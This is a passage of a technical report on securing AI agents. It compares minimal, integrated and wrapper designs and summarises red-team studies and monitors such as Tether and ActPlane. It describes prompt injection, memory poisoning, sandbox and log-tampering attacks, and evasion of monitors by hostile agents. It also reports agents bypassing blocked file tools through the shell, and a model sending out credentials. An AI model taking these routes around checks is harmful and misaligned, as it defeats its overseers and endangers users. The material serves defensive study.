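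Supporters reply that clear boundaries make each part simpler. Provos and colleagues found OpenSSH's code easier to understand and audit after the split. Heiser cites a 569-line Ethernet driver for LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775 lines. The drivers may differ in features, so the design may not explain the whole gap.

The strongest remaining objection is that code outside the kernel can still have enough authority to compromise the system. One of the five flaws that Biggs and colleagues marked as unaffected was in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needs access to a shared hardware connection, and an attacker could use that access to replace the phone's unsigned start-up software, which runs before the kernel. Even a verified kernel cannot prevent this. Klein and colleagues likewise point out that moving memory allocation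 out of seL4 leaves the allocator in the TCB. The move allows separate verification, but the allocator still has to be correct.

### Which results apply to agents

The speed objection matters much less for agents. Even Mach's slow message round trip took only 230 microseconds, less than a thousandth of a model call that lasts one second. Starting a fresh container for each tool call can add a significant delay, but sending messages between processes that are already running would not noticeably slow an office assistant.

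The containment results depend on boundaries that hardware enforces. OpenSSH's child process cannot write to the monitor's memory because the kernel and the processor prevent it. If the office assistant's mail tool and policy check are two modules in one Python program, malicious code in the mail tool can alter the check, even if the modules are in separate source files. Running them as separate processes under separate accounts restores the boundary, as long as the host kernel is not compromised. Some agent runtimes are structured like microkernels, and a reviewer should check whether their parts are isolated in this way or separated only in the source code.

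Other results depend on programs with fixed behaviour. OpenSSH's monitor can reject a request that arrives at the wrong stage because every login follows a known protocol. The office assistant may read the mail and the budget in either order, depending on what the employee typed, so the order of its requests is a much weaker sign of whether they are legitimate. Its monitor can still withhold the mail password and send messages on the assistant's behalf, just as OpenSSH's monitor withholds the private key. A developer can also specify a policy checker exactly enough to prove that it applies its rules correctly, but cannot specify what the employee meant that exactly.

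The percentages from the Linux and browser studies do not apply to agents, because those studies counted programming flaws and prompt injection often works without one. Even a small, isolated and fully verified core will pass a harmful request that the policy permits, such as a request to email the wrong colleague.

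## Choosing between minimal, integrated and wrapper designs

Several open-source assistants do much the same work but arrange their trusted code very differently. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) sorted them into four groups and attacked one member of each. Some designs did better than others, but mostly for reasons other than the amount of code.

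### Where five assistants put their code

OpenClaw is an integrated design, meaning that one trusted program also holds the tools, memory, messaging channels and scheduling. This program, the Gateway, is a single long-running process that holds the credentials, policy and stored state. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the Gateway owns every connection to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and checks the format of each request from the user's desktop application, browser or paired devices. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes optional sandboxes that run the agent's commands away from the Gateway, by default with no network access and a read-only system. However, a new installation has sandboxing turned off and runs commands directly on the host without asking the user.

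NanoClaw is a minimal design. Its trusted core does little besides isolation, message passing and policy checks. One program on the host routes messages, and each active session's agent runs in its own Docker container. According to NanoClaw's developers, the host writes incoming messages to one small database and reads the replies from another. Sessions share files and memory within a group but not across groups. Early in 2026, VentureBeat reported about 500 lines of core logic that a person could audit in eight minutes. The developers now estimate that auditing their 29,300 lines would take an afternoon. The two counts probably cover different things, but a buyer should still check the current size.

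Nanobot is a minimal design too. Its Python core has fewer than 6,000 lines and does little more than run the loop between the model and the tools. Most functions are tools that use the same interface as third-party tools. Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default.

NEAR AI prioritized security in IronClaw and accepted fewer features than OpenClaw has. It wrote IronClaw in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. According to NEAR AI's *IronClaw*, untrusted tools run as WebAssembly, a program format that gives a tool only the abilities its host program supplies. A tool needs explicit permission to make web requests, use secrets or call other tools. Before sending a tool's web request, IronClaw checks the destination against a list of approved addresses, scans the request for leaked secrets and adds the credential without exposing it to the tool. It then scans the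 reply.

IronClaw is not especially small. It has a scheduler, a web interface, a searchable memory, a PostgreSQL database and a feature that writes new tools on request. Some of its workers run inside the main process. Pirch and colleagues note that the WebAssembly sandbox covers only tools that IronClaw calls directly, not tools on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

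NVIDIA's NemoClaw is a wrapper design. It runs unmodified OpenClaw in a container controlled by a separate runtime called OpenShell. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Details*, OpenShell's own gateway runs on the host, outside the container, and holds the policy and the real credentials. The container receives only placeholders, which OpenShell replaces with the real credentials as requests leave. The agent can write to two folders and can only read the system's files. A small plugin inside OpenClaw tells the model what the policy allows, so that the model can distinguish a refusal from a network fault.

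NVIDIA's argument for this arrangement is that an agent with full access and built-in guardrails is "a long-running process policing itself". If the agent is compromised, its guardrails may be too, whereas OpenShell's checks run in a separate process. The runtime can also enclose other agents, such as Claude Code and Codex.

### AgentKernel, a large security layer

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes integrating the security functions into one system while leaving the agent untrusted. The system would verify agents' identities, filter incoming text, label the contents of memory and control actions. The agent would reach models, tools and storage only through three adapters.

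AgentKernel would first use fixed rules to compare a tool call with the agent's permissions. If the call is ambiguous or could do serious harm, a second model checks whether it fits the user's goal, and may refer the question to a person. AgentKernel then turns the permission into a list of allowed files and network addresses for the tool and every process the tool starts. It enforces the list through eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small monitoring and control programs inside the kernel. Afterwards, AgentKernel compares a record of what happened with the agent's stated plan.

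Permissions come from the developer, the operator and the current context, and an action needs all three:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

Suppose the office assistant's developer lets it email anyone, the firm lets it email only colleagues, and the current task lets it email only Dana. The assistant can then email only Dana. A careless edit to the firm's rules could not override the developer's rules or the task's.

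AgentKernel's drawback is its large TCB. It includes a remote registry that issues agents' identities, a local program that holds each agent's private key, the three adapters, the eBPF system and the cryptographic code. It also includes two language models, one that screens incoming text for manipulation and one that judges tool calls. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they have not minimised this TCB, and that nobody has yet measured how well the two models resist attack in this role. The three narrow adapters limit the ways an agent can reach the trusted code, but all the code behind them still has to work correctly. AgentKernel's speed and security have also not yet been thoroughly tested under realistic workloads, so the case for it currently rests on argument.

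### Sixteen attacks on four assistants

Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw, NemoClaw, IronClaw and Nanobot, each of which had the most GitHub stars in its group. They did not test NanoClaw. They assumed an attacker who knew the source code and default settings but had no direct access to the machine. In 11 of the 16 scenarios, the attacker was someone whose messages the agent accepts. In the other 5, the attack came through a malicious skill, which is a set of written instructions for a task that may include its own programs.

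Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers restored to a saved clean state before every test. An agent's report of its actions can be wrong, so the researchers attached eBPF monitors to the agent and to every process and container it started. The monitors recorded the event the attacker wanted, such as a write to a protected file, even if the agent later undid the change. The researchers tried each attack up to three times and counted it as a success if any trial worked. All four agents used the same open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122b-a10b.

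The researchers kept the recommended default settings where they could, because most users keep them. They turned on Nanobot's sandbox, as its documentation recommends, but left OpenClaw's off. They also fixed a setup bug in NemoClaw and disabled an IronClaw search feature that needed an outside account.

The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded:

| Mechanism under attack | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot |
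|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Isolation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network filtering | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Logging | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 |

Two attacks worked on all four agents, none of which had protection against them. In one, a user told the agent a secret and another user got it by asking. In the other, the attacker had the agent send an unsolicited message to a third person.

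The tool-interface attacks either planted a command in a file the agent was asked to read or used a skill that downloaded and ran more code. IronClaw resisted the planted command, and the skill attack did not apply to it.

The isolation attacks stole another user's secret, altered another user's data, listed other users' accounts, read a file belonging to another skill, and overwrote the agent's memory. All four agents put the output of every tool into the same model context, so text from one tool can influence how the agent uses the next one.

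The five sandbox attacks were rewriting the agent's own code, extracting its standing instructions, reading secrets from its environment, stealing credentials from the user's home folder, and changing the configuration to disable security measures. All five worked on OpenClaw and none worked on Nanobot. Only the configuration change worked on IronClaw, and only the extraction of standing instructions worked on NemoClaw. Pirch and colleagues attribute these two successes to minor mistakes in otherwise effective sandboxes.

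Network filtering stopped just one attack on one agent, when NemoClaw blocked a request to fetch an arbitrary web address. IronClaw fetched the address because its list of approved addresses covers only its sandboxed tools.

In the first logging attack, the attacker placed a secret in the session log, then told the agent to delete it. This worked on every agent except Nanobot. Most of these agents keep their log in an ordinary file that a tool or skill can overwrite. The second attack exploited weaknesses in the security audit features and worked on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, the only two agents that had them. OpenClaw's audit searched for `eval`, a function that runs text as code, but recognised only calls with both parentheses on the same line, so an attacker could avoid detection by adding a line break between them.

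### What the results show about size

The most useful comparison is between OpenClaw and NemoClaw, because NemoClaw contains OpenClaw. NemoClaw has more code in total, yet five fewer attacks succeeded against it. The five it stopped were attempts to rewrite the agent's code, change its configuration, read secrets from its environment, steal credentials and fetch an arbitrary page. Both tests used largely the same agent, although with different messaging services. The main difference was that NemoClaw's agent had less authority over the host and the network.

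Nanobot's perfect sandbox score probably has the same explanation. Its core is small, but the researchers had also switched on its sandbox and did not test it with the sandbox off. Nanobot might have failed several of these tests without the sandbox, and OpenClaw might have passed several with one. Where Nanobot had no comparable protection, its small core didn't stop either tool-interface attack or the attacks on its memory and on another skill's files.

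Seven attacks succeeded against each of Nanobot and IronClaw, but only three of these were the same. Four attacks did not apply to IronClaw, because it lacked the targeted feature or for similar reasons. Of the attacks that did apply, IronClaw failed 58% and Nanobot 47%. Leaving out a feature improves security for someone who doesn't need it, but is not evidence that the remaining code is sound.

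OpenClaw's immaturity also complicates the comparison. Pirch and colleagues, who tested version 2026.4.15, blame its result partly on gaps between its documented security plans and its code. According to OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, version 2026.4.23 let the agent change only a short list of settings in the Gateway's configuration. Earlier versions instead listed the settings it could not change. Even with this fix, an agent that can run commands on the host could presumably edit the configuration file directly.

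Counting attacks also treats them all as equally serious. Reading a web page counts as much as rewriting the agent's code, even though many users want their assistant to read web pages. The next table recalculates the totals under different assumptions. In the third row, rewriting the agent's code, stealing credentials and changing the configuration each count five times, a weight invented for illustration.

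| Way of counting | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All successful attacks | 16 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Without the three attacks on other users | 13 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| With three serious attacks weighted 5 | 28 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| All attacks, with GPT-5.5 as the model | 5 | not tested | 6 | not tested |

The second row suits an assistant with one user. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that one Gateway is meant for one person or a team whose members trust each other, and that everyone who can message the agent shares its authority. By that standard, one user reading another's conversation is expected behaviour. A firm that shares one assistant among employees with different access rights should still treat such access as a leak.

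The last row, where OpenClaw does better than IronClaw, is not a fair comparison, because the researchers reworded some of the attacks on IronClaw for the newer models but mostly did not do so for OpenClaw, to save money. Why the attacks failed matters more. The five that failed on IronClaw with the original model also failed with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5, as one would expect if IronClaw's code was blocking them. OpenClaw's code had not changed between tests, so the drop from 16 to 5 must come from the model's behaviour, which an attacker can try to get around by repeatedly rewording a request. On IronClaw, a simple prompt injection overcame Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal to reveal another user's secret. GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret and then blacked out part of it in the reply.

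Three trials are also too few to rule out an attack, because one that works 20% of the time would fail all three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

The study gives fairly good evidence that restricting authority stops particular attacks, but almost none about the effect of size alone. It tested one agent of each type, and no two of them differed only in size.

### When moving code out of the core helps

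Developers usually make a core smaller by moving its functions into tools, skills or plugins. As with the office assistant's mail tool, this helps only if the moved code loses authority. Pirch and colleagues set the same condition and add that something must check the moved code's interactions with the core.

Every plugin installed in OpenClaw belongs to the TCB. OpenClaw's documentation says that plugins run inside the Gateway's process without a sandbox, so a malicious plugin would have the Gateway's authority. The documentation also describes "a core that stays deliberately small", with messaging channels, model providers and memory as plugins. Automated tests stop developers from importing code across the boundary between plugins and core. This separation makes the code easier to maintain and lets users remove what they don't need, but it doesn't reduce the authority of the plugins that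 remain.

AIOS, a research runtime for agents, has a similar gap despite borrowing the structure of an operating system. It gives agents system calls for reaching models, memory and tools. But as Zou and colleagues point out, agents submitted to its server run in the same process as its kernel and can bypass those calls.

NanoClaw comes closer to meeting both conditions. Its agents run in containers that can access only the folders the user has shared. By default, the agents have no API keys, and they send messages to the host through the databases. But the container does not limit what the host does on the agent's behalf, such as sending the messages in the outgoing database.

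IronClaw meets both conditions for its WebAssembly tools, which can make web requests only through the host. A tool that runs in the main process or on an MCP server needs a separate assessment.

### The case for integration

Dividing an agent into separate parts can leave each check without information it needs. Zou and colleagues describe an attacker who hides instructions in a comment on a proposed software change. A reviewing agent reads the comment and saves a poisoned summary in memory. Later, a deploying agent retrieves the summary, trusts it and releases malicious code. Separate checks might approve every step, because the comment is ordinary text, saving a summary is normal and the deploying agent is allowed to deploy software. An integrated layer could label the summary as coming from an outsider and keep that label until the final decision.

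NemoClaw, a wrapper, refused the arbitrary web address but let the agent message a stranger. OpenShell's network rules can limit requests by destination, method, path and program. If the assistant is allowed to use Telegram and the recipient's identity is inside the message, these rules cannot distinguish a colleague from a stranger. A check in the messaging tool could tell them apart because the tool has the recipient's identity.

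Stages that share labels all depend on the component that assigns them. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make trusted and untrusted text hard to tell apart, so that a saved item is labelled as more trustworthy than it is. Later stages would then rely on the wrong label, though AgentKernel's limits on files and network addresses might still contain the damage.

Integration also avoids some interfaces between programs. NemoClaw's installer must verify that it is connecting to a genuine OpenShell gateway. For managed installations, it accepts only one exact version of OpenShell, and on Linux it also checks where the existing service and its program came from. It does not use the service if it cannot determine the version. OpenClaw on its own needs none of these checks, each of which adds code to write and maintain.

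A single set of rules is easier to keep consistent. Zou and colleagues argue that current agents combine filters, memory stores and policy engines with incompatible labels, so bypassing one component can break assumptions on which the others depend. However, consistent policy doesn't require a single process. AgentKernel itself uses different mechanisms for identity, input, memory and actions because each fails in a different way.

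Where the shared policy runs matters more. Zou and colleagues criticise Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit for running its policy engine in the agent's process, where compromised code could alter it. But they allow AgentKernel to run as an embedded library. They argue that the agent could not bypass the adapters because it would have no credentials or connections of its own. In an embedded version, that seems to require keeping the credentials and the final checks in another process.

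Ease of use is probably the most persuasive argument for an integrated design for most buyers. OpenClaw's developers offer the same product to a person with a laptop and to a team that wants a hardened installation, and only the configuration differs. Pirch and colleagues object that ordinary users cannot be expected to know which settings are safe. This objection applies more to OpenClaw's defaults than to integration, since an integrated assistant could ship with its sandbox on.

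### Which design suits which agent

An integrated assistant makes most sense for one person on their own machine. The United Nations University's *From laptop to organization* calls OpenClaw's single-user architecture correct for that purpose but a security failure across an organisation. Even a single user should turn on the sandbox if the assistant reads messages from strangers. A firm might also choose an integrated security layer if its rules must still apply as data moves through several tools and into memory, provided it has the staff to review that much trusted code.

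A minimal design is better when the agent needs only a few tools and someone will read the code. The office assistant, with its four tools, is a good candidate. The advantage shrinks if employees keep asking for new messaging channels and plugins, especially if these run with the core's authority.

IronClaw's approach is most useful for an agent that runs many third-party tools, because each tool starts with few permissions. The owner has to decide which permissions to grant, and a careless owner may grant too many.

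A wrapper is the practical choice for a firm that depends on an existing agent and cannot rewrite it. It protects the host and the network well, but everything inside it still shares one compartment. OpenClaw's documentation notes that running the whole application in a virtual machine does not separate its components from each other. Employees who should not see each other's data therefore need separate wrapped copies.

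The firm must also decide how much to wrap. NemoClaw encloses all of OpenClaw, so the Gateway is no longer in the TCB for rules that protect the host. OpenClaw can instead use OpenShell to sandbox only the agent's commands. The Gateway is then safer from those commands, but it stays in the TCB, and a flaw in it could still expose the host and every credential it holds.

If the firm were building the office assistant from scratch, it would do better to start with a small core, with the code tool in a container and the mail password outside that container. If its employees already relied on OpenClaw, one wrapped copy per employee would be a reasonable substitute. With either design, the firm would still need to check the recipient of each message at a point where the software can identify that recipient.

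## Deciding where requests are checked

Suppose a firm wants its AI office assistant to send mail only to colleagues. A developer could write that rule into the model's instructions, or enforce it in the mail tool, the agent runtime, a separate gateway process, the operating system or the network. These places differ in what information the check can use, what can bypass it and what it adds to the trusted computing base (TCB).

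| Place | Information available | Ways around it | Added to the TCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The whole conversation | The model ignores or misreads the rule | The model |
| Individual tool | That tool's arguments, such as the recipient | Another tool with the same effect | The tool, and every other tool with the same effect |
| Agent runtime | Tool name, arguments, session history | Whatever a script does once it is running | The runtime and every library it loads |
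| Separate gateway process | Requests that the developer routes through it | Local tools and direct connections | The gateway, and whatever forces traffic through it |
| Operating system | Files, programs, network addresses, parent processes | Operations that no kernel hook covers | The kernel and the monitor inside it |
| Network | Destination, and content if unencrypted | Approved services that pass data on | The proxy |

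### Rules in the prompt

A rule in the prompt is easy to write, and the model can apply it using all the information it has about the task. But an attacker who misleads the model also compromises the check, because the model performs it.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) compares a list of permitted tools in the prompt with a proxy that hides forbidden tools from the model. The proxy cut unauthorised calls to zero, which is unsurprising because a model can hardly call a tool it is never offered. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports that, without such a proxy, models made unauthorised calls in 48.5% to 68.5% of cases with prompt instructions alone, and in 4.0% to 37.0% with a tool-by-tool list in the prompt. Hiding tools would not help with the office assistant's mail rule, because the assistant needs the mail tool and the danger lies in who receives the mail.

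A model may execute a request even when it notices that the claim behind it is forged. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) examined 509 cases in which models executed a request, and in 25 of them the same response also described the claim as forged. Some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, held back once they detected a forgery.

The conversation can also be misleading. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the employee, so nothing in the conversation marked it as hostile. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats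 the model's own judgement only as a first filter that reduces the number of bad requests reaching the real check.

### Checks in single tools

Moving the rule into code removes the dependence on the model, but only for the code that contains the rule. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined how often coding agents have this problem by looking for equivalents of 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks. (Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged mode.) Only 11 mechanisms had an equivalent, and 65 had none. Another 26 existed in a weakened form that relies on the model's obedience or on a check that some other path avoids. The remaining 14 worked too differently for the usual security reasoning to apply.

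The 65 missing mechanisms can't be counted as 65 vulnerabilities, because Li and colleagues looked for protections inside the agent, and the host can supply some of them from outside, for example by capping the memory of the agent's container. The researchers also based most of their verdicts on their reading of documentation and designs. They tested 25 of the mechanisms in 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Sixteen behaved as predicted, seven needed a more precise description, and two turned out to exist in a weakened form.

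In some runs, a script issued the agent's tool calls instead of a model, which showed what the software would block regardless of the model's behavior. In others, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol chose the calls, with five runs per test. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even in the mode that skips approvals, but a shell command could write there. GPT-6.1-Sol wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

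Network access followed the same pattern. The built-in tools for fetching web pages in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address, but a shell command could reach an internal machine in all three agents. Li and colleagues conclude that these products place their checks in individual tools, not in the process that runs all the tools.

The shell result comes from the approval-skipping mode, which Anthropic's documentation says to use only in containers or virtual machines where Claude Code can't cause damage. By default, Codex CLI confines commands with a kernel sandbox and Claude Code asks the user for approval. Even so, the file tool's refusal could mislead a developer who saw it, since they might reasonably think the folder was protected.

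A developer can test for this. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes an agent that needed someone's authority to release a record. One of its tools could grant that authority, so the agent granted it to itself and released the record. The paper also describes a test that tries to place a record somewhere forbidden through every tool that can place one, and requires each attempt to be refused. The equivalent test for the office assistant would try to reach an outside address through every tool that can send anything, including the code tool.

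### How many paths each place covers

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and identifies which of them a check in each position would cover. A gateway in front of the tool servers covers one path, calls over HTTP, or three if the developer also routes local tool servers through it. Permission rules in the runtime cover five, including shell commands when the runtime launches them. A monitor in the kernel could cover 13, and the only path it would certainly miss is a tool that runs inside the runtime and changes only memory.

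Five paths avoid every position except the kernel:

- a tool inside the runtime opens a file or connection directly
- a program asks a local helper to act for it
- the agent schedules a job for later
- a background process keeps working after its tool call has ended
- a tool server sends a request back to the agent

The kernel covers four of these, and covers the scheduled job only if the job later triggers something the monitor watches.

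The first path on this list is doubtful for at least one product. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as examples, but according to a guide from the University of Vermont, Claude Code applies its permission rules to those tools before they run.

Toyoda and colleagues derived most of these results by reasoning. Their experiments replayed 15 fixed actions covering four of the paths, while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. Runtime permissions and a gateway together checked every tool call, but the other eight actions, including writing files, starting programs and reading credentials, went ahead unchecked.

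The study's kernel monitor was ActPlane (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which checked only seven of the 15 actions. A kernel monitor attaches to hooks, which are points in the kernel where it can run its own code. ActPlane missed the seven tool calls because none of its hooks covered them, and it missed one network message because of a documented gap. A buyer should therefore ask which hooks a kernel product uses. In this study, "checked" means only that an action passed through a check, so a product could score well on coverage and still make bad decisions.

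### The semantic gap

The kernel covers the most paths but has the least information about an action's purpose. If a script in the code tool opens an encrypted connection to the firm's mail server, the kernel has the program's name and the server's address but not the recipient, the same limit that OpenShell's network rules have with Telegram. The mail tool has the recipient's name but no information about what the script is doing. This mismatch between the level at which people write a policy and the level at which software can enforce it is called the semantic gap.

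In ordinary software, several layers share the work of checking requests. In an example from *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the kernel controls which files a browser may write, and the browser controls which cookies go to which website. An agent turns a sentence directly into low-level actions, with no layer in between to enforce rules of intermediate detail.

Even simple rules are awkward to enforce at the kernel level. Linux has several calls that do nearly the same thing, such as `open` and `openat`, and a monitor must handle all of them. *ClawLess* (2026) adds that one call may need different permissions depending on its arguments. An ActPlane rule that blocks `git` does not block a home-made program that does the same job, although the monitor can still detect that program's writes and connections. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for securing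 agents' actions, concludes that kernel checks suit unconditional bans and should back up checks that have more context.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much context real rules need by studying 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. About 83% of the rules concerned something the operating system could in principle observe, such as a command or the contents of a file. But only 26% of those spelled out the exact commands and files. The rest depended on the current task or used phrases like "the full test suite", which someone has to look up in the project.

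ActPlane has an agent write the exact rule, since the agent has already read the project, and has the kernel enforce it. The test used 190 short coding sessions built around 38 of the rules. Some sessions broke a rule openly, and others did so inside a script or a harmless-looking file. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, while three checks at the level of tool calls detected 34% to 40% and missed nearly all the hidden violations. ActPlane slowed the agent's work by about 2%.

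ActPlane also explains each refusal, for example by telling the agent to run the tests first. Agents complied after 98% of detections with these explanations and 31% without them. These figures are for cooperative agents. A hostile agent could write weak rules for itself, so Zheng and colleagues guarantee protection only for rules loaded before the agent starts.

ActPlane's stated TCB also excludes its compiler, which turns written rules into a form the kernel can use. But the rules loaded before the agent starts seem to pass through this compiler too, and a bug that dropped one of them would break the policy. The compiler therefore meets the test for inclusion in an inventory of trusted components.

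### How Tether infers actions from system calls

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, approach the gap from below, by working out from system calls what a command has done. In their example, an agent may read a sensitive inventory file and may upload a harmless report to GitHub, but must not upload the inventory. It runs three commands:

| Command | Main system calls | Inferred action | Decision |
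|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | open, read, connect, send | upload(report, GitHub) | Allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | open, read, write | copy(inventory, report) | Allow, and mark the report as sensitive |
| Upload the report again | open, read, connect, send | upload(report, GitHub) | Refuse |

The first and third commands are identical, so a check that examined each command alone would have to treat them the same way. Tether rejects the third because it has recorded what the second did.

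Watching a command run is normally risky because the command may do damage before the monitor decides whether to allow it. Tether therefore runs each command on a disposable layer over the real file system. The command can read real files, but its changes stay in the layer, and a proxy holds its network requests. Tether translates the command's system calls into a sequence drawn from 11 abstract actions and checks each action against the policy. If the policy permits them all, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

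The memory consists of labels. Write σ(*f*) for the label of file *f*, T for the label of everything the model has read so far, and ⊔ for the stricter of two labels. In slightly simplified form, the main rules are:

- read(*f*): T becomes T ⊔ σ(*f*)
- write(*f*): σ(*f*) becomes σ(*f*) ⊔ T
- copy(*f*, *g*): σ(*g*) becomes σ(*f*) ⊔ the label of *g*'s folder
- upload(*f*, *host*): allowed if T ⊔ σ(*f*) is public, or if the policy approves the host

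Copying the inventory does not change T because the contents never reach the model. If the agent had displayed the inventory on screen instead, T would have become sensitive, and Tether would have blocked every later upload to an unapproved host, regardless of which file was being uploaded.

System calls do not show how a program uses data internally, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This avoids missed leaks but causes some false alarms.

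Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two collections of coding and administration tasks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. They compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model judges each action:

| Monitor | Attacks caught, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
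| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Tether's false-alarm rate was 2.3% on the first collection and 5.0% on the second. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, which many owners would want to know about. Another 17 came from commands such as a search through every folder, which opens sensitive files even if nobody wants their contents.

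The perfect score covers only runs whose every action Tether could trace. Among the other runs that could be replayed, 28% in one collection and 22% in the other required someone to judge content, such as whether a permitted edit to a program was malicious, and no monitor of this kind can do that. Many of the rest used databases or background processes, which Tether can block outright but cannot yet trace.

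The policy was also refined using benchmark runs, so it may do less well on attacks it was not tuned against. In a separate test, a hostile agent got past an early version of Tether 40% of the time. After two rounds of repairs the rate was zero, though on only ten tasks.

False alarms would probably outnumber caught attacks in daily use. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether would catch it and also block about 47 harmless runs (999 × 0.047).

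Tether's trusted computing base (TCB) is large for a system with such a compact policy. It includes the host kernel, the tracing software, the file layer, the proxy, the code that infers actions, and the compiler and runtime of Lean, the language the policy is written in. Sistla and colleagues proved properties of the policy in Lean, but the proofs start from the abstract actions and do not cover the code that infers them. The tracing software also slows commands considerably, and the prototype can read encrypted web traffic only for the simulated services in the tests.

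In the office assistant, Tether would be most useful around the code tool, where it could stop a script from copying payroll data into a file and uploading it. The rule about colleagues would still belong in the mail tool.

### Separating the decision from its enforcement

Checking a request means deciding whether the policy permits it and holding it back until that decision is made. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) assigns these jobs to separate components, as is standard in access control. A policy decision point evaluates each request, and a policy enforcement point, here a gateway in front of the tools, carries out the decision. This separation lets several enforcement points use the same set of rules. Both components belong in the TCB because a failure in either can let a forbidden request through.

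If no clear verdict arrives, the enforcement point should refuse the request. Li and colleagues tested this in Claude Code and Codex CLI, which both use a model to judge actions, by feeding each product five kinds of failed reply, including malformed text and silence. Both products blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries. However, Codex CLI stored its verdicts in a file that the agent could write to. An enforcement point that relied on such a file would let the agent approve its own requests.

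The decision point also needs an up-to-date history of the session. Muruaga's system forbids certain combinations of actions, such as reading confidential documents and sending mail outside the firm in the same session. On 544 data-theft cases from a public benchmark, a full list of forbidden pairs stopped every theft, but with one pair missing, 39.9% succeeded. Even a full list can fail when two requests arrive at the same time. If one sub-agent asks to read the payroll file while another asks to send outside mail, and the decision point checks both against the same empty history, it will allow both. Muruaga therefore requires the decision point to handle such requests one at a time. This need not be slow, since 99% of decisions took less than a quarter of a millisecond, not counting network delays.

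According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, several enforcement points can count as one reference monitor if together they check every security-relevant action before it happens and cannot be bypassed. Adding more enforcement points does not guarantee this. Toyoda and colleagues note that no combination of gateways and runtime checks covers the five paths that only a kernel monitor can reach. Combining runtime rules with a kernel monitor gives better coverage, because the runtime can check the in-memory tools that the kernel monitor misses.

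The points where requests are checked must also apply the same policy. According to the University of Vermont's guide, Claude Code's permission rules govern its built-in file tools, and a kernel sandbox governs shell commands and any programs they start. An administrator who wants to keep Claude out of the payroll folder must block access in both. Users cannot override an administrator's ban in the permission rules, but they can expand what the sandbox lets commands read. A ban may therefore hold for the file tools but fail for a shell command, the same gap that Li and colleagues found.

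Exceptions can also create a gap. According to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code cannot run a command inside its sandbox, it falls back on the permission rules and may ask the user. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can then lead to a command running outside the sandbox.

### Checks that run too late

A check in the right place can still run too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloads a project to review someone's changes, and the project's settings file defines a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a certain moment. Claude Code read these settings while starting up, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder, so the attacker's command had already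 run when the question appeared.

The other two flaws were similar. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before reading or running anything from the project's configuration. Saltzer and Schroeder included start-up in complete mediation for this kind of reason. Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a project and loading its settings with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

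The order of steps within a check also matters. A file inside a permitted folder may be a link to one outside it, so Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, has to follow the link and then check the resulting path. ActPlane's `block` rule refuses a prohibited operation before it happens, while its `kill` rule ends the offending program just afterwards. The `kill` rule may be enough when a program has started an unwanted job, but it acts too late to prevent one from sending out the payroll file.

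## Isolating the agent's parts from one another

Isolation confines a running program to certain files, network addresses and system services, whether or not anyone recognises its requests as harmful. This limits the damage the program can do when a check is late or missing.

### How each technique confines code

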